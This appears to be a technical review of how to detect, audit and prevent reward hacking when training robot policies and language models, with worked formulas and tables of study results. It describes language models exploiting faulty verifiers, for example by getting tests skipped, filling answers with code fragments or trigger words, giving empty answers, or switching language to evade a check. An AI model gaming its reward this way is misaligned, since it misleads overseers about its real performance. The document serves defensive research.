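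In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) measured how pass rates changed as a language model learned to program from incomplete tests. Its pass rate on the full tests peaked at 0.49 near training step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while its pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why the true return can rise and then fall as a policy is trained on a proxy reward. Suppose x measures how reliably a robot arm reaches an object and y measures how hard it presses, both from 0 to 1. The proxy reward is 2x + y, but the true reward is 2x − y. At first, training increases x twice as fast as y, so both rewards rise. Once x reaches 1, only y can still increase, which raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

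| Stage | x | y | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaching is perfect | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| End of training | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The fault was present from the start, but the gains in reaching hid it. In experiments on small simulated tasks with random rewards, Karwowski and colleagues found such a fall in 19.3% of cases.

Stronger learners do not always hack more. *SpecBench* (2026) found that more capable coding agents had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though the gap never disappeared. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less hacking in larger models, but a reward based only on outcomes still favored the wrong behavior at 32 billion parameters. Extra ability can help a learner do the task properly as well as exploit the reward. The strength beyond which a reward fails therefore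 depends on which is easier, and practitioners have to look for that limit during training.

### What to track after acceptance

The main quantity to track is the task metric, measured on test episodes that do not affect training. Counting clear exploits gives a later warning. In the programming study, Beigi and colleagues date the start of sustained hacking to step 164, more than 60 steps after true performance peaked. Between the peak and step 164, many solutions passed the incomplete tests but only part of the full set.

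Developers can also monitor the gap between the training reward and a more trusted score. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a language model's grading so that they could measure this gap exactly. They also tracked how many of the highest-scoring outputs exploited the planted biases. Using both signals, they estimated when hacking began in six runs, with onsets ranging from step 68 to step 478. Two further settings showed no hacking.

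Monitors that read each output separately missed three of the six onsets. An agent that compared outputs from early and late in training found all six, with an average error of 20 steps. The agent works backwards from later outputs, so it is better at locating an onset than at giving early warning. For a robot, the equivalent is watching the highest-reward episodes from several checkpoints side by side.

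Impossibly high predictions from the critic can also be a warning sign. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests whether learning from a new experience would make the policy worse, and rejects the experience if so. Without this test, the critic in one run on Ant predicted returns far above any achievable value while true performance collapsed. A practitioner can calculate an upper limit on returns in advance. For example, if the reward is at most 1 per step and γ is 0.99, no return can exceed 100, so a higher prediction must be wrong.

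The same log should include force, acceleration and the separate reward components.

### Spending a limited budget on better checks

A stronger check, such as a person's review of a video, may be impractical for every episode. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies which results to check when a language model gives several answers to each prompt and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If one of 16 answers passes the weaker check, its advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is 3.75, but if eight pass, each has an advantage of 0.97. A false pass does the most damage when few other answers pass, so the researchers checked those groups first.

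The size of the penalty also matters, because if all the passes in a group are false and each receives the ordinary failure reward, every answer has the same score and the learner gets no signal from the group. Li, Wang and colleagues set the reward for a false pass as far below the failure reward as the pass reward was above it, so training pushes away from false passes instead of toward them. On programming problems, this reduced hacking to near zero within about ten steps in all three seeds. When groups were checked in random order with the same penalty, 36% to 52% of answers were still hacks late in training, and about twice as many checks were used. Their analysis assumes that the stronger check is reliable. Robot training with PPO has no such groups, but the same logic favours reviewing rare, unusually high-scoring episodes first.

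### When to test again

Rewards start to fail at such different points in training that one later test is not enough. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training language-model agents, describes audits every one to three days across 147 environments. The auditors looked for large clusters of identical scores and inspected the three best sessions in each environment. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) also describes regular audits, because a changing policy may find shortcuts that screening before training missed. Its trainers gave confirmed hacks a reward of zero, and such hacks stayed below 2% of attempts.

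The reward function needs a test outside the regular schedule after a sudden jump in reward, or after the learner gets a larger network, finer control or better sensors, since any of these upgrades can move the learner past the upper limit. The new test should include recent episodes, because the old sample contains only the behaviour of weaker learners.

A reward function also needs a new test after every repair, and that test should cover more than the repaired fault. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of three known loopholes, the model switched to the third, which accounted for 85% to 91% of all hacks within 60 steps.

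### When to stop and how far to go back

The training reward and the task metric together suggest what to do.

| Reward | Task metric | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Continue |
| Rising | Flat | Inspect the reward components and the best episodes |
| Rising | Falling | Stop, go back to an earlier checkpoint and repair the reward |
| Falling | Falling | Go back and check the training settings first |

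A drop in success rate is good evidence of a failing reward only if it is larger than chance would produce. At a true success rate of 80%, the difference between two tests of 100 episodes each has a standard error of 5.7 points, so a drop of less than about 11 points is weak evidence. The highest score among many checkpoints is also partly due to luck, so that checkpoint needs a fresh test before it serves as the baseline.

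Without a task metric, Karwowski and colleagues offer a rule based on the proxy alone. Training stops when

(gain in proxy return) / (change in behaviour) < sin θ × ‖R‖

Here R is the proxy written as a list of numbers, ‖R‖ is its length and θ is the largest plausible angle between it and the true reward. In the robot-arm example, θ is 53° and the threshold is 1.79. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit of change until reaching is perfect and 1 afterwards, so the rule stops training exactly at the peak. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward but gave up 10% to 44% of that reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also needs a trustworthy limit on θ, which is hard to obtain for a newly generated reward.

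Repairing the reward after stopping may not remove what the policy has learned about hacking. Beigi and colleagues switched a hacking model to the full tests, and hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. When they restored the faulty reward after 80 steps, hacking became sustained again in 22 steps, compared with 164 from the start of training. Part of this speed may come from general programming skill, which they did not rule out by trying the same switch on an equally trained model that had never hacked. Still, the result is a reason to go back to a checkpoint from before the task metric peaked, rather than the last one before the alarm.

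A fork test can then show whether the repair worked. It trains two copies from that checkpoint, one on the old reward and one on the repaired reward, and must run past the point where the task metric fell before.

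## Checking graders written by language models to train language models

Reinforcement learning is also used to train language models, and language models increasingly write the rewards for this training too. In the setup described earlier, the learner gives several answers to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the average for that prompt. A verifier scores each answer, usually giving 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Most verifiers judge the finished answer rather than each step, so checking a verifier mainly means finding out which answers it accepts.

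### Tests, checking programs and rubrics

Verifiers take three common forms. In mathematics, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference answer. In coding, tests run the learner's program on inputs with known outputs. A legal memo has no single correct answer, so another language model, the judge, scores it against a rubric, a list of criteria.

Language models now write all three. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of language models for legal, tax and journalistic work. For one of the rewards used to train them, people collected contested political issues from more than 100 countries, and a system generated rules for how the learner should respond to each. A judge then used the rules as rubrics, though people had reviewed only some of them.

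*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent choose or build a reward for each prompt. If no tool in its library fits, the agent downloads a suitable reward model or writes a checking program in Python. A separate module analyses and runs each new program before it enters the library. Training with these rewards raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score across mathematics, coding, translation and conversation from 37.8 to 41.7. Training with GPT-5 as the judge raised it to 39.9, and training with rewards that people had chosen for each task lowered it to 33.6. These scores measure the whole system, so they don't show how many faulty programs the module caught.

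A verifier that runs without errors can still give the wrong verdict in two ways. A false rejection gives no reward to a correct answer, as when a program that compares text rejects "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2". A false acceptance rewards a wrong answer. For example, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites judges that approved a response consisting only of a colon.

Suppose one of eight answers to a prompt is correct. If the verifier accepts only that answer, the answer's advantage is 2.65 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.38. If the verifier rejects all eight, they all score 0 and the learner gets no signal from the prompt. If the verifier accepts the correct answer and one wrong answer, each has an advantage of 1.73, so training reinforces them equally.

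### Testing verifiers on varied solutions

Verifying is harder than learning in one respect, because a verifier must accept every valid solution, while a learner needs to find only one. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models write verifiers for 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks. The verifier checks which software tools an agent called in 95 tasks, the agent's interactions or the resulting state of a simulated environment in 80, and a code change in 47.

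The model writing the verifier receives the same instruction and environment as an agent that has to solve the task. It may test its draft on solutions of its own. Yin and colleagues then freeze the verifier and run it on hidden cases, 4,993 in all:

| Kind of case | Correct verdict | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Accept | 222 |
| Valid variant | Accept | 1,344 |
| Ordinary error | Reject | 2,629 |
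| Attack on the verifier | Reject | 798 |

The valid variants change the wording, code or method but still meet every requirement. The attacks include faking signs of success and trying to interfere with the check.

The hidden cases and the benchmarks' own verifiers can also be wrong, so Yin and colleagues audited both with six checks:

1. **Replay.** The benchmark's verifier must agree with the label of every case.
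2. **Repeatability.** A second run from the same starting state must give the same verdict.
3. **Provenance.** Each recorded verdict must be traceable to the exact case and version of the verifier.
4. **Consistent labels.** Two cases that look identical to the verifier cannot have opposite labels.
5. **Trivial verifiers.** The cases must expose a verifier that accepts everything, rejects everything or accepts only the reference solution.
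6. **Mutation testing.** If someone alters one check in the benchmark's verifier, the verdict on at least one case must change.

The audit removed 45 of the original 267 tasks. It removed 35 of them because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. Training on those 35 tasks would have rewarded a learner for getting tests skipped.

The main score is the percentage of valid solutions accepted plus the percentage of invalid ones rejected, minus 100. A verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. The table shows six of the 19 models, with each figure rounded separately.

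| Model | Valid accepted | Invalid rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4% | 83.3% | 35.7 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

The software around the model also affects the score. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the best result, 66.2, in Claude Code, its developer's coding tool. Yin and colleagues generated each verifier once and ran no significance tests, so small differences between models mean little. But all 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones, so a low rate of successful attacks can be misleading. On the tasks that involve checking interactions or a simulated environment, GPT-5.6-sol's verifiers accepted none of the attacks, but they also accepted only 23.0%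 of the valid solutions.

### Requirements that the task does not contain

Most false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every case in their task. Yin and colleagues had GPT-6-astra generate a separate batch of verifiers under four conditions, and 68 to 75 of the 222 verifiers in each condition rejected every case. These verifiers accounted for more than 93% of the false rejections in each condition. Running one known correct solution through each verifier would have caught all of these verifiers.

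Yin and colleagues read 16 faulty verifiers closely and found that each included a requirement that was not in the task. In a banking task, the agent had to submit a credit-card application and record why the customer was closing an account. The verifier's list of permitted tools omitted a harmless one for looking up disputed payments. All nine valid solutions used that tool, so the verifier rejected them. In a retail task, a verifier identified office items with a list of keywords that lacked "headphones", so it counted two items instead of three.

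The models had tested their drafts, but the tests missed these faults for two reasons. Eight of the 16 verifiers had passed tests that used only solutions the faulty check allowed. For example, if a verifier wrongly forbids changes to one folder, test solutions that change only other folders won't reveal the fault. The models submitted the other eight verifiers even though no complete valid solution had passed them in testing. Yin and colleagues chose these 16 to explain known failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each cause is.

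More reasoning did not solve the problem. At high effort, GPT-6-astra's score rose by 0.5 points in one setting and fell by 1.3 in the other. The model was allowed 20 test executions per task, and in the first setting the number of runs that used all 20 rose from 4 to 77 of 127. Many had no executions left to test the finished verifier. A developer can reserve some executions for that test and trace each condition in the verifier to a sentence in the task. If a condition has no such sentence, the developer needs to test the verifier on a solution that violates the condition but still completes the task.

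### Altering the inputs

Fuzzing means feeding a program many altered inputs to find those it handles wrongly. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fuzzed verifiers for arithmetic answers, tool calls and short programs. Ray wrote two versions of each verifier, one deliberately faulty and one strict, then generated altered answers with known labels and looked for those that the faulty version accepted and the strict one rejected.

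The faulty arithmetic verifier accepted an answer if the right number came first anywhere in the text, even if the learner then gave a different final answer. It accepted 83% of wrong answers. For tool calls, Ray added one check at a time:

| Check added | Wrong calls accepted |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 87.4% |
| The tool is the right one | 74.8% |
| The values are right | 37.4% |
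| There are no extra fields | 24.8% |
| No field occurs twice | 12.4% |
| The answer contains nothing but the call | 0.0% |

Ray planted the faults and wrote the strict versions to fix them, so the final zero shows only that the fixes covered the altered inputs. A more informative test used the existing open-source program math-verify, which accepted all 40 correct answers and 10 of 60 that Ray had labelled wrong. All ten contained the correct number but did not mark it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on what the task asks for. A stricter verifier rejected the ten and still accepted all 40 correct answers, but it could parse only 76% of the inputs, compared with 90% for math-verify.

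A third program, jsonschema, failed to parse any of 80 faulty tool calls and so accepted none of them. It would probably have rejected correct calls in the same format too. A fuzzing report should therefore count parsing failures separately from rejections and cover correct answers as well as faulty ones.

Faults like these are easy to find without reading the code. Ray ran 100 searches that drew from a fixed pool of answer templates and had access only to the reward, and 94 of them fooled the faulty arithmetic verifier within two attempts. In a longer search that kept and altered high-scoring templates, the average reward reached 0.97, although the strict verifier accepted only 15% of the answers.

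*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of tasks for agents that use email, calendars and other apps in a simulated phone. Its verifier compares the agent's actions with a correct sequence, ignoring actions that only read information. It requires exact matches for items such as the identity of an email and uses a language model to compare free text.

Froger and colleagues tested the verifier by altering correct sequences of actions in ways known to keep them valid or make them invalid, then checking whether the verdict changed as it should. For example, swapping two independent actions should not change the verdict, but replying to the wrong email should cause a rejection. These tests are quick to run after every change, but they cover only mistakes that somebody has thought of, so Froger and colleagues also labelled 450 real runs by hand.

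| Verifier | Agreement with people | Accepted runs that were correct | Correct runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Gaia2's verifier | 98% | 99% | 95% |

When the language model judged runs on its own, nearly half of those it accepted were failures. Dividing the verdict into exact checks and small judgements worked much better. But when Froger and colleagues trained an agent on an early version of their verifier, the agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex fragments of code, which the language model inside the verifier accepted even though they contained no answer. Adding a check on the style of the message stopped this. The 450 labelled runs came from agents that had not trained against the verifier, so a high score on them would not have ruled out this kind of exploit.

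### Separating a judge's opinion from its noise

A judge can give the same answer different scores when rerun. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of agents that operate computers, found that rerunning a judge on identical input reversed 6% to 9% of its verdicts. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found changes in 21.2% of individual comparisons between two models, although the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. A stable average does little to help training, because each update depends on the individual verdicts.

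Chen and colleagues screen their judges for this problem before training. They take a fixed set of prompts with several answers each and have the judge score every answer several times. The variance between repeated scores of the same answer is the judge's noise, σ²_judge. The variance between answers to the same prompt, using one score for each, is the total spread, σ²_total, which includes the noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is then

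SNR² = σ²_total / σ²_judge − 1

If a grader's repeated scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of 0.10 and its scores for different answers have a standard deviation of 0.11, SNR² is 0.21. Noise then accounts for 83% of the variance that training would treat as differences in quality. If the standard deviation across different answers is 0.20 instead, SNR² is 3 and noise accounts for 25%.

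Chen and colleagues used this ratio to choose the judge model, its instructions, its reasoning effort and the number of criteria per request. They found that it helped predict whether a reward would rise during training. They used it only to discard bad configurations, which is sensible because a judge that always prefers longer answers would also have an excellent ratio.

A judge with little noise may also give too many answers the same score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures the share of answer pairs with the same reward. If six of eight answers score 0.8 and the others score 0.6 and 0, 15 of the 28 pairs (53.6%) are ties, and the model cannot learn from these scores which of the six is best.

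Using several judges reduces random noise but, as with LEARN-Opt's analysers, not the errors they share. In *OSReward*, a majority vote among the three best judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone. At least one judge was right in 99% of cases, but there was no way to tell which from the vote. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with rubrics and found that averaging several judges was no better than using the best one. Results improved when they gave more weight to confident judges and excluded answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. Disagreement is therefore useful for deciding which answers to leave out of training, even when the right verdict is unknown.

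### When errors are random

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the damage depends less on how often errors occur than on whether the learner can exploit them. The simplest case is an error that depends on nothing except whether the answer is correct. Let a be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and b the share of correct answers that it rejects. The expected reward is 1 − b for a correct answer and a for a wrong one, so the difference is

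J = 1 − a − b

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the difference is 0.6 instead of 1. The theory that Gupta and Joshi describe predicts that the speed of learning is proportional to J. If J is 0, the learner gets no useful signal, and if J is negative, it learns the wrong answers.

Some models tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment in the review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which gives J = 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which the theory does not predict. False acceptances also did more harm than false rejections at the same J. Random errors can delay the final result and also lower it, especially if the training budget is fixed.

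The score in VerifierBench is 100 × J, averaged over tasks, and GPT-6-astra scored 62.1. Its errors were far from random. About a third of its verifiers in the separate batch rejected everything, so a learner would get no signal from those tasks, while most of the others would work well. Using this model's verifiers would therefore probably reduce the number of usable tasks rather than slow learning to about 62% of the normal speed on every task.

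### When the learner can exploit them

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained two language models for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because they knew every correct answer, they could track true performance throughout.

| Planted error | Effect on true performance |
|---|---|
| Random false acceptances or rejections | Mostly a delay |
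| Rejects correct answers with a common formula marker | Delay |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse |

According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy was 85.6% with the perfect verifier, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error. The effects differed so much because a learner that began with "Certainly" usually still worked through the sum, while one that mentioned Python wrote code it could not run and made up the output.

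Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a pattern t:

C(t) = average of A\*(y) over all answers y that contain t

A\*(y) is the advantage an answer would have under the perfect verifier. C(t) is positive if answers with the pattern are better than average and negative if worse. Across many three-token patterns, the outcome depended on C(t) and on how common the pattern was before training.

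| Pattern before training | Usually in better answers | Usually in worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Plateau | Collapse |
| Rare | Spreads, then plateau | Mostly disappears |

Two further tests separate this effect from the error rate. In the first, the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, yet the learner ended up worse than with near misses on both sides, probably because the reward pushed its estimates in one direction. In the second, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so at the start it rejected almost all correct answers. Both learners recovered, one by switching to Chinese and the other by inserting repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

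These errors are artificial, but Gupta and Joshi cite similar failures with real judges. In one study, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty verifier with the perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier in one step out of ten turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse required using it in every second step. Even then, learners usually kept producing the pattern and combined it with correct reasoning.

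### An experiment on ordinary leaky tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring errors rather than planted ones. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and these accept some wrong programs. An extended version has about 105 additional tests per problem. Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, rewarding one group with the original tests and the other with the additional ones, with five seeds per group. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, including the rule that a gap under 1.5 percentage points would count as acceptably small.

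Reward during training was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. On 292 new problems, however, the model trained on the additional tests scored only 0.20 points higher. The upper limit of the one-sided 95% interval was 0.75, well within the margin. Zhang scored both groups with additional tests of the same kind, which should if anything have favoured the group trained on them.

Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the additional tests and found that 48% contained genuine bugs. Most of the rest failed because of faults in the additional tests or in the problems themselves. But the share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 buggy programs were different,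 so the learner had no single trick to repeat.

A small audit predicted which problems would have higher rates of these errors. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the additional ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the same share during training. Repairing the tests of the 18 worst problems would remove about half the false acceptances.

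Together, the two experiments support the review's main conclusion. A verifier with many false acceptances did little damage in Zhang's experiment, while one that started with few caused a collapse in Egashira and colleagues' experiment. The tasks and models differed, though, and Zhang's result covers only small models and short runs. An 800-step follow-up with two other small models found no growth in false acceptances, but it had enough statistical power for only one of them. The review's evidence is also narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

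To be useful as a warning, the term "exploitable" must also cover errors that have not yet caused damage. The table of common and rare patterns offers a way to judge errors in advance. A developer can sample answers from the untrained model, have people label a few hundred, and look for features that are common among false acceptances. A feature that is also associated with worse answers needs fixing first. The developer should repeat this with answers from later checkpoints.

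### What carries over to control rewards

Some of these checks apply directly to rewards for robots. Besides replaying one known success, a practitioner can replay successes that used other valid methods, which would expose a reward that recognizes only one. For example, if a reward for opening a cabinet is given only for touching the handle, a recording in which the arm pulls the edge of the door should reveal the problem. A practitioner can also remove the final step from a successful recording and check that the score falls.

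The distinction between common and rare patterns is also useful. In DoorKey, for example, stepping forward is common from the start but only weakly correlated with success. We can make the same two measurements for any reward component by checking how often early episodes earn it and whether those episodes succeed more often than others. The second measurement requires some successes, which a new control policy may not have. Zhang's audit has the same limitation because it relies on an untrained model that already solves some problems. For a robot, the audit would have to use a later checkpoint.

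The calculations with J do not apply to control tasks. They assume that each answer is either right or wrong and that training compares answers to the same prompt, so adding 0.1 to every reward in a group changes nothing. In a control task, the same change can encourage the hovering described earlier. Most control rewards also do not need screening for judge noise, because a program normally returns the same number for the same state and action. Screening becomes relevant when a model scores videos of the robot.

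A faulty reward is also more serious in control than in language model training. A robot usually trains on a single reward function, so one that never rewards success wastes the whole run. A language model may train on hundreds of tasks with separate verifiers, and if one verifier rejects everything, only that task is wasted.

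## Automatic use or approval after checks

A check on a reward matters only if its result can change what happens next. A developer can arrange this in four ways:

1. Use at once. Training starts on the first program that runs.
2. Automatic choice during training. Software compares the candidates as training goes on and moves to whichever looks best.
3. An automatic gate. Software tests a candidate first and may abstain, which means keeping the existing reward.
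4. Human approval. A person sees the evidence and decides.

Using a reward without checking it first makes sense when most candidates are sound and a failed run wastes few resources. In Wang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro's first programs for DoorKey led to 99.5% success with the fuller prompt, leaving almost nothing for a check to catch. A poor reward in simulation is also easy to correct later, because the developer can stop the run, return to a checkpoint and try another. Checks also have drawbacks, because probe runs require extra training and a false alarm can lead the model to damage a working reward.

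### Automatic choice during training

Automatic selection works best when a bad choice does little harm. In ORSO, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each candidate reward function, so a bad choice wastes one portion of the training and leaves the other policies unchanged. If there is only one learner, a bad choice can damage the policy the developer wants to keep.

Wu and colleagues tested the single-learner version on FrankaCabinet with three reactive selectors, which change the reward in response to recent results. They compared these with direct use and with the fixed switch after 50 epochs, using eight seeds for each method.

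| Method | Peak success | Confidence interval | Runs in which the selector switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative periodic selector | 0.051 | 0.014 to 0.097 | 4 of 8 |
| Moving-average selector | 0.113 | 0.068 to 0.160 | 7 of 8 |
| Latest-result selector | 0.092 | 0.052 to 0.137 | 7 of 8 |
| Direct use | 0.215 | 0.059 to 0.402 | – |
| Fixed switch after 50 epochs | 0.389 | 0.236 to 0.523 | – |

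All three selectors did clearly worse than the fixed switch. They also averaged lower than direct use, but that difference could be due to chance.

Wu and colleagues list five ways in which a selector can fail:

- It never switches.
- It finds no reliable checkpoint.
- It waits until the useful period has passed.
- It switches without any gain.
- It picks a reward whose early lead does not last.

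The selectors switched in 18 of the 24 runs, so failure to switch explains at most six of the poor results. Most of the others must have come from switching late or to the wrong reward. That fits the fork tests on this task, which were uninformative at the earliest checkpoint. Wu and colleagues did not test ORSO itself, so the result is evidence against only one kind of automatic choice, simple reactive rules for a single learner.

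### Choosing a schedule on some seeds and testing it on others

The fixed switch had an advantage in that comparison if Wu and colleagues picked it after seeing results from the same seeds. To check for this, they chose a schedule for each family of rewards using three seeds, then evaluated it unchanged on the other five.

| Family of rewards | Schedule chosen on three seeds | Peak success on the other five |
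|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | Switch after 50 epochs | 0.394 |
| Generated, lightly curated | Direct use | 0.125 |
| Generated, minimally filtered | Switch after 50 epochs | 0.800 |

For the hand-designed family, the published results for each seed show how close the choice was.

| Schedule | Average on the three selection seeds | Average on the five held-out seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use | 0.141 | 0.259 |
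| Switch after 50 | 0.380 | 0.394 |
| Switch after 50, with old-critic shaping | 0.376 | 0.276 |
| Switch after 100 | 0.348 | 0.163 |

The chosen schedule also did best on the held-out seeds, which is mild evidence in its favour. But it beat the version with shaping by only 0.004 on the selection seeds. A slightly different result on one seed could have led to the selection of a schedule that scored 0.276.

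Two tables give different results for the lightly curated family on the held-out schedule, 0.298 in one and 0.125 in the other, both for five seeds. If the tables share the same runs, 0.298 cannot be the result of direct use. Direct use averaged 0.145 over all eight seeds, a total of 1.16, while five seeds averaging 0.298 would already total 1.49.

The 0.298 could belong to the switch after 50 epochs. In that case, the switch would have averaged about 0.06 on the three selection seeds and direct use about 0.18, which would explain the choice of direct use. That frozen choice would then have scored 0.125, worse than the switch's 0.298. This is a guess, because Wu and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. A baseline called "one-shot oracle" also has two scores, 0.228 in the main comparison and 0.018 in the selector comparison.

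Freezing a choice before the final test is good practice because the test can then reveal a bad choice. But three seeds are still too few to choose well on a task where results vary this much.

### Switching when a rubric stops separating answers

Automatic switching has had better results in language-model training. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents RACE, in which one 8-billion-parameter model alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, the model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a smaller frozen judge scores them against a rubric. In the rubric phase, the model learns to write better rubrics.

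RACE compares the scores within each group of eight answers. If the scores differ enough, it uses the group to update the policy. If both the scores and the answers are nearly the same, it ignores the group. If the scores are nearly equal but the answers differ, the rubric has failed to separate them, so RACE saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for the rubric phase.

RACE switches to the rubric phase when many groups have high, nearly equal scores over several batches, and switches back when the rubric reward stops improving. It also adjusts its thresholds to keep the phases near 25 and 12 steps, so the timing depends partly on a preset target.

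| Switching rule | Average on eight benchmarks | Rubric score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered, with adjusted thresholds | 73.0 | 49.2 |
| Triggered, with fixed thresholds | 72.1 | 47.1 |
| Random phase lengths | 71.4 | 45.3 |
| Fixed phases of 50 steps | 71.3 | 44.3 |

The triggered versions lead on both measures, but the table omits the spread across training runs. The phases also differ in both length and timing, so a fixed schedule of 25 and 12 steps would be a fairer comparison.

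RACE has an easier problem than the FrankaCabinet selectors. Each policy step produces 512 scored answers, so the trigger has plenty of data. The phases also repeat, so a late switch does little harm.

The trigger measures whether scores differ, not whether the better answer scores higher. The rubric phase doesn't check this either, because it rewards a new rubric for widening the old rubric's score difference, whichever answer was ahead. If the old rubric gave a wrong answer 0.82 and a right one 0.80, a new rubric that scores the wrong answer 0.05 above the right one earns the maximum reward of 1, and one that scores the right answer 0.05 above the wrong one earns −1. If the old scores were equal, a tie-breaking rule determines which answer the new rubric is rewarded for scoring higher.

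The RewardBench 2 scores, which measure agreement with independent labels, suggest that the old order was right often enough for Chen and colleagues' rubrics to improve. A developer who copies the method should still keep a set of labelled answers and check the order against it after every rubric phase.

### A gate that can ignore the model's advice

An automatic gate should be able to reject all of a model's suggestions. *CALIPER* (Chen, Ban and Fu, 2026) describes such a gate for a search through molecules, where each measurement is expensive and the aim is to find molecules that do well on two properties. A language model predicts both properties for every molecule in advance and states its confidence. For each property, the gate compares three options: weighting the predictions equally, weighting them by the stated confidence, or dropping them. It favours the option that would best have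 explained the measurements so far.

The next table gives the hypervolume, a score for the range of good trade-offs found, where higher is better.

| Dataset | No predictions | Predictions always used | Predictions through the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESOL | 0.716 | 0.726 | 0.725 |
| FreeSolv | 0.622 | 0.574 | 0.622 |
| Lipophilicity | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.931 |

The differences on ESOL and Lipophilicity are smaller than the standard errors over five seeds. The clearest benefit is on FreeSolv, where the predictions made the search worse and the gate prevented this. The gate could not improve on the search without predictions there, because that search had already found the best possible result.

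Abstaining did not fully prevent the harm from bad advice. In a simulated test where all the advice was misleading, the search scored 0.436 without advice and 0.392 when it always used the advice. A version that gave less weight to inaccurate advisers, but lacked the full gate, scored 0.426, recovering about 78% of the loss.

The full gate cannot abstain completely either. After n measurements, its formula leaves a weight of at least

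1 − √(n / (n + 4))

on using the predictions, however bad they have been. That is 18% after eight measurements and 11% after 16. A gate for rewards should be able to bring the weight of a harmful candidate to zero.

CALIPER's tests also add almost no computation, because the search already makes the measurements they use. A reward gate often requires training before there is anything to measure.

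### When a gate pays

The inputs in this example are invented. Suppose 60% of candidates are sound, and a gate passes 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the faulty ones. Out of 100 candidates, the result is:

| | Passed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Faulty | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

Of 100 candidates, 62 pass the gate and 54 of those are sound, so the gate raises the share of sound rewards from 60% to 87%. It rejects 32 faulty candidates and 6 sound ones.

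Let L be the loss from training on a faulty candidate and C the cost of testing one candidate. Losing a sound candidate also costs something, because the developer has to find another. Without a gate, a developer who keeps trying candidates meets 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67 faulty ones on average before the next sound one, so each lost candidate costs about 0.67L. The gate pays if

C < 0.32L − 0.06 × 0.67L = 0.28L

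In general, if p is the share of sound candidates and the gate passes a share s of the sound ones and f of the faulty ones, the condition is

C < (1 − p)(s − f)L

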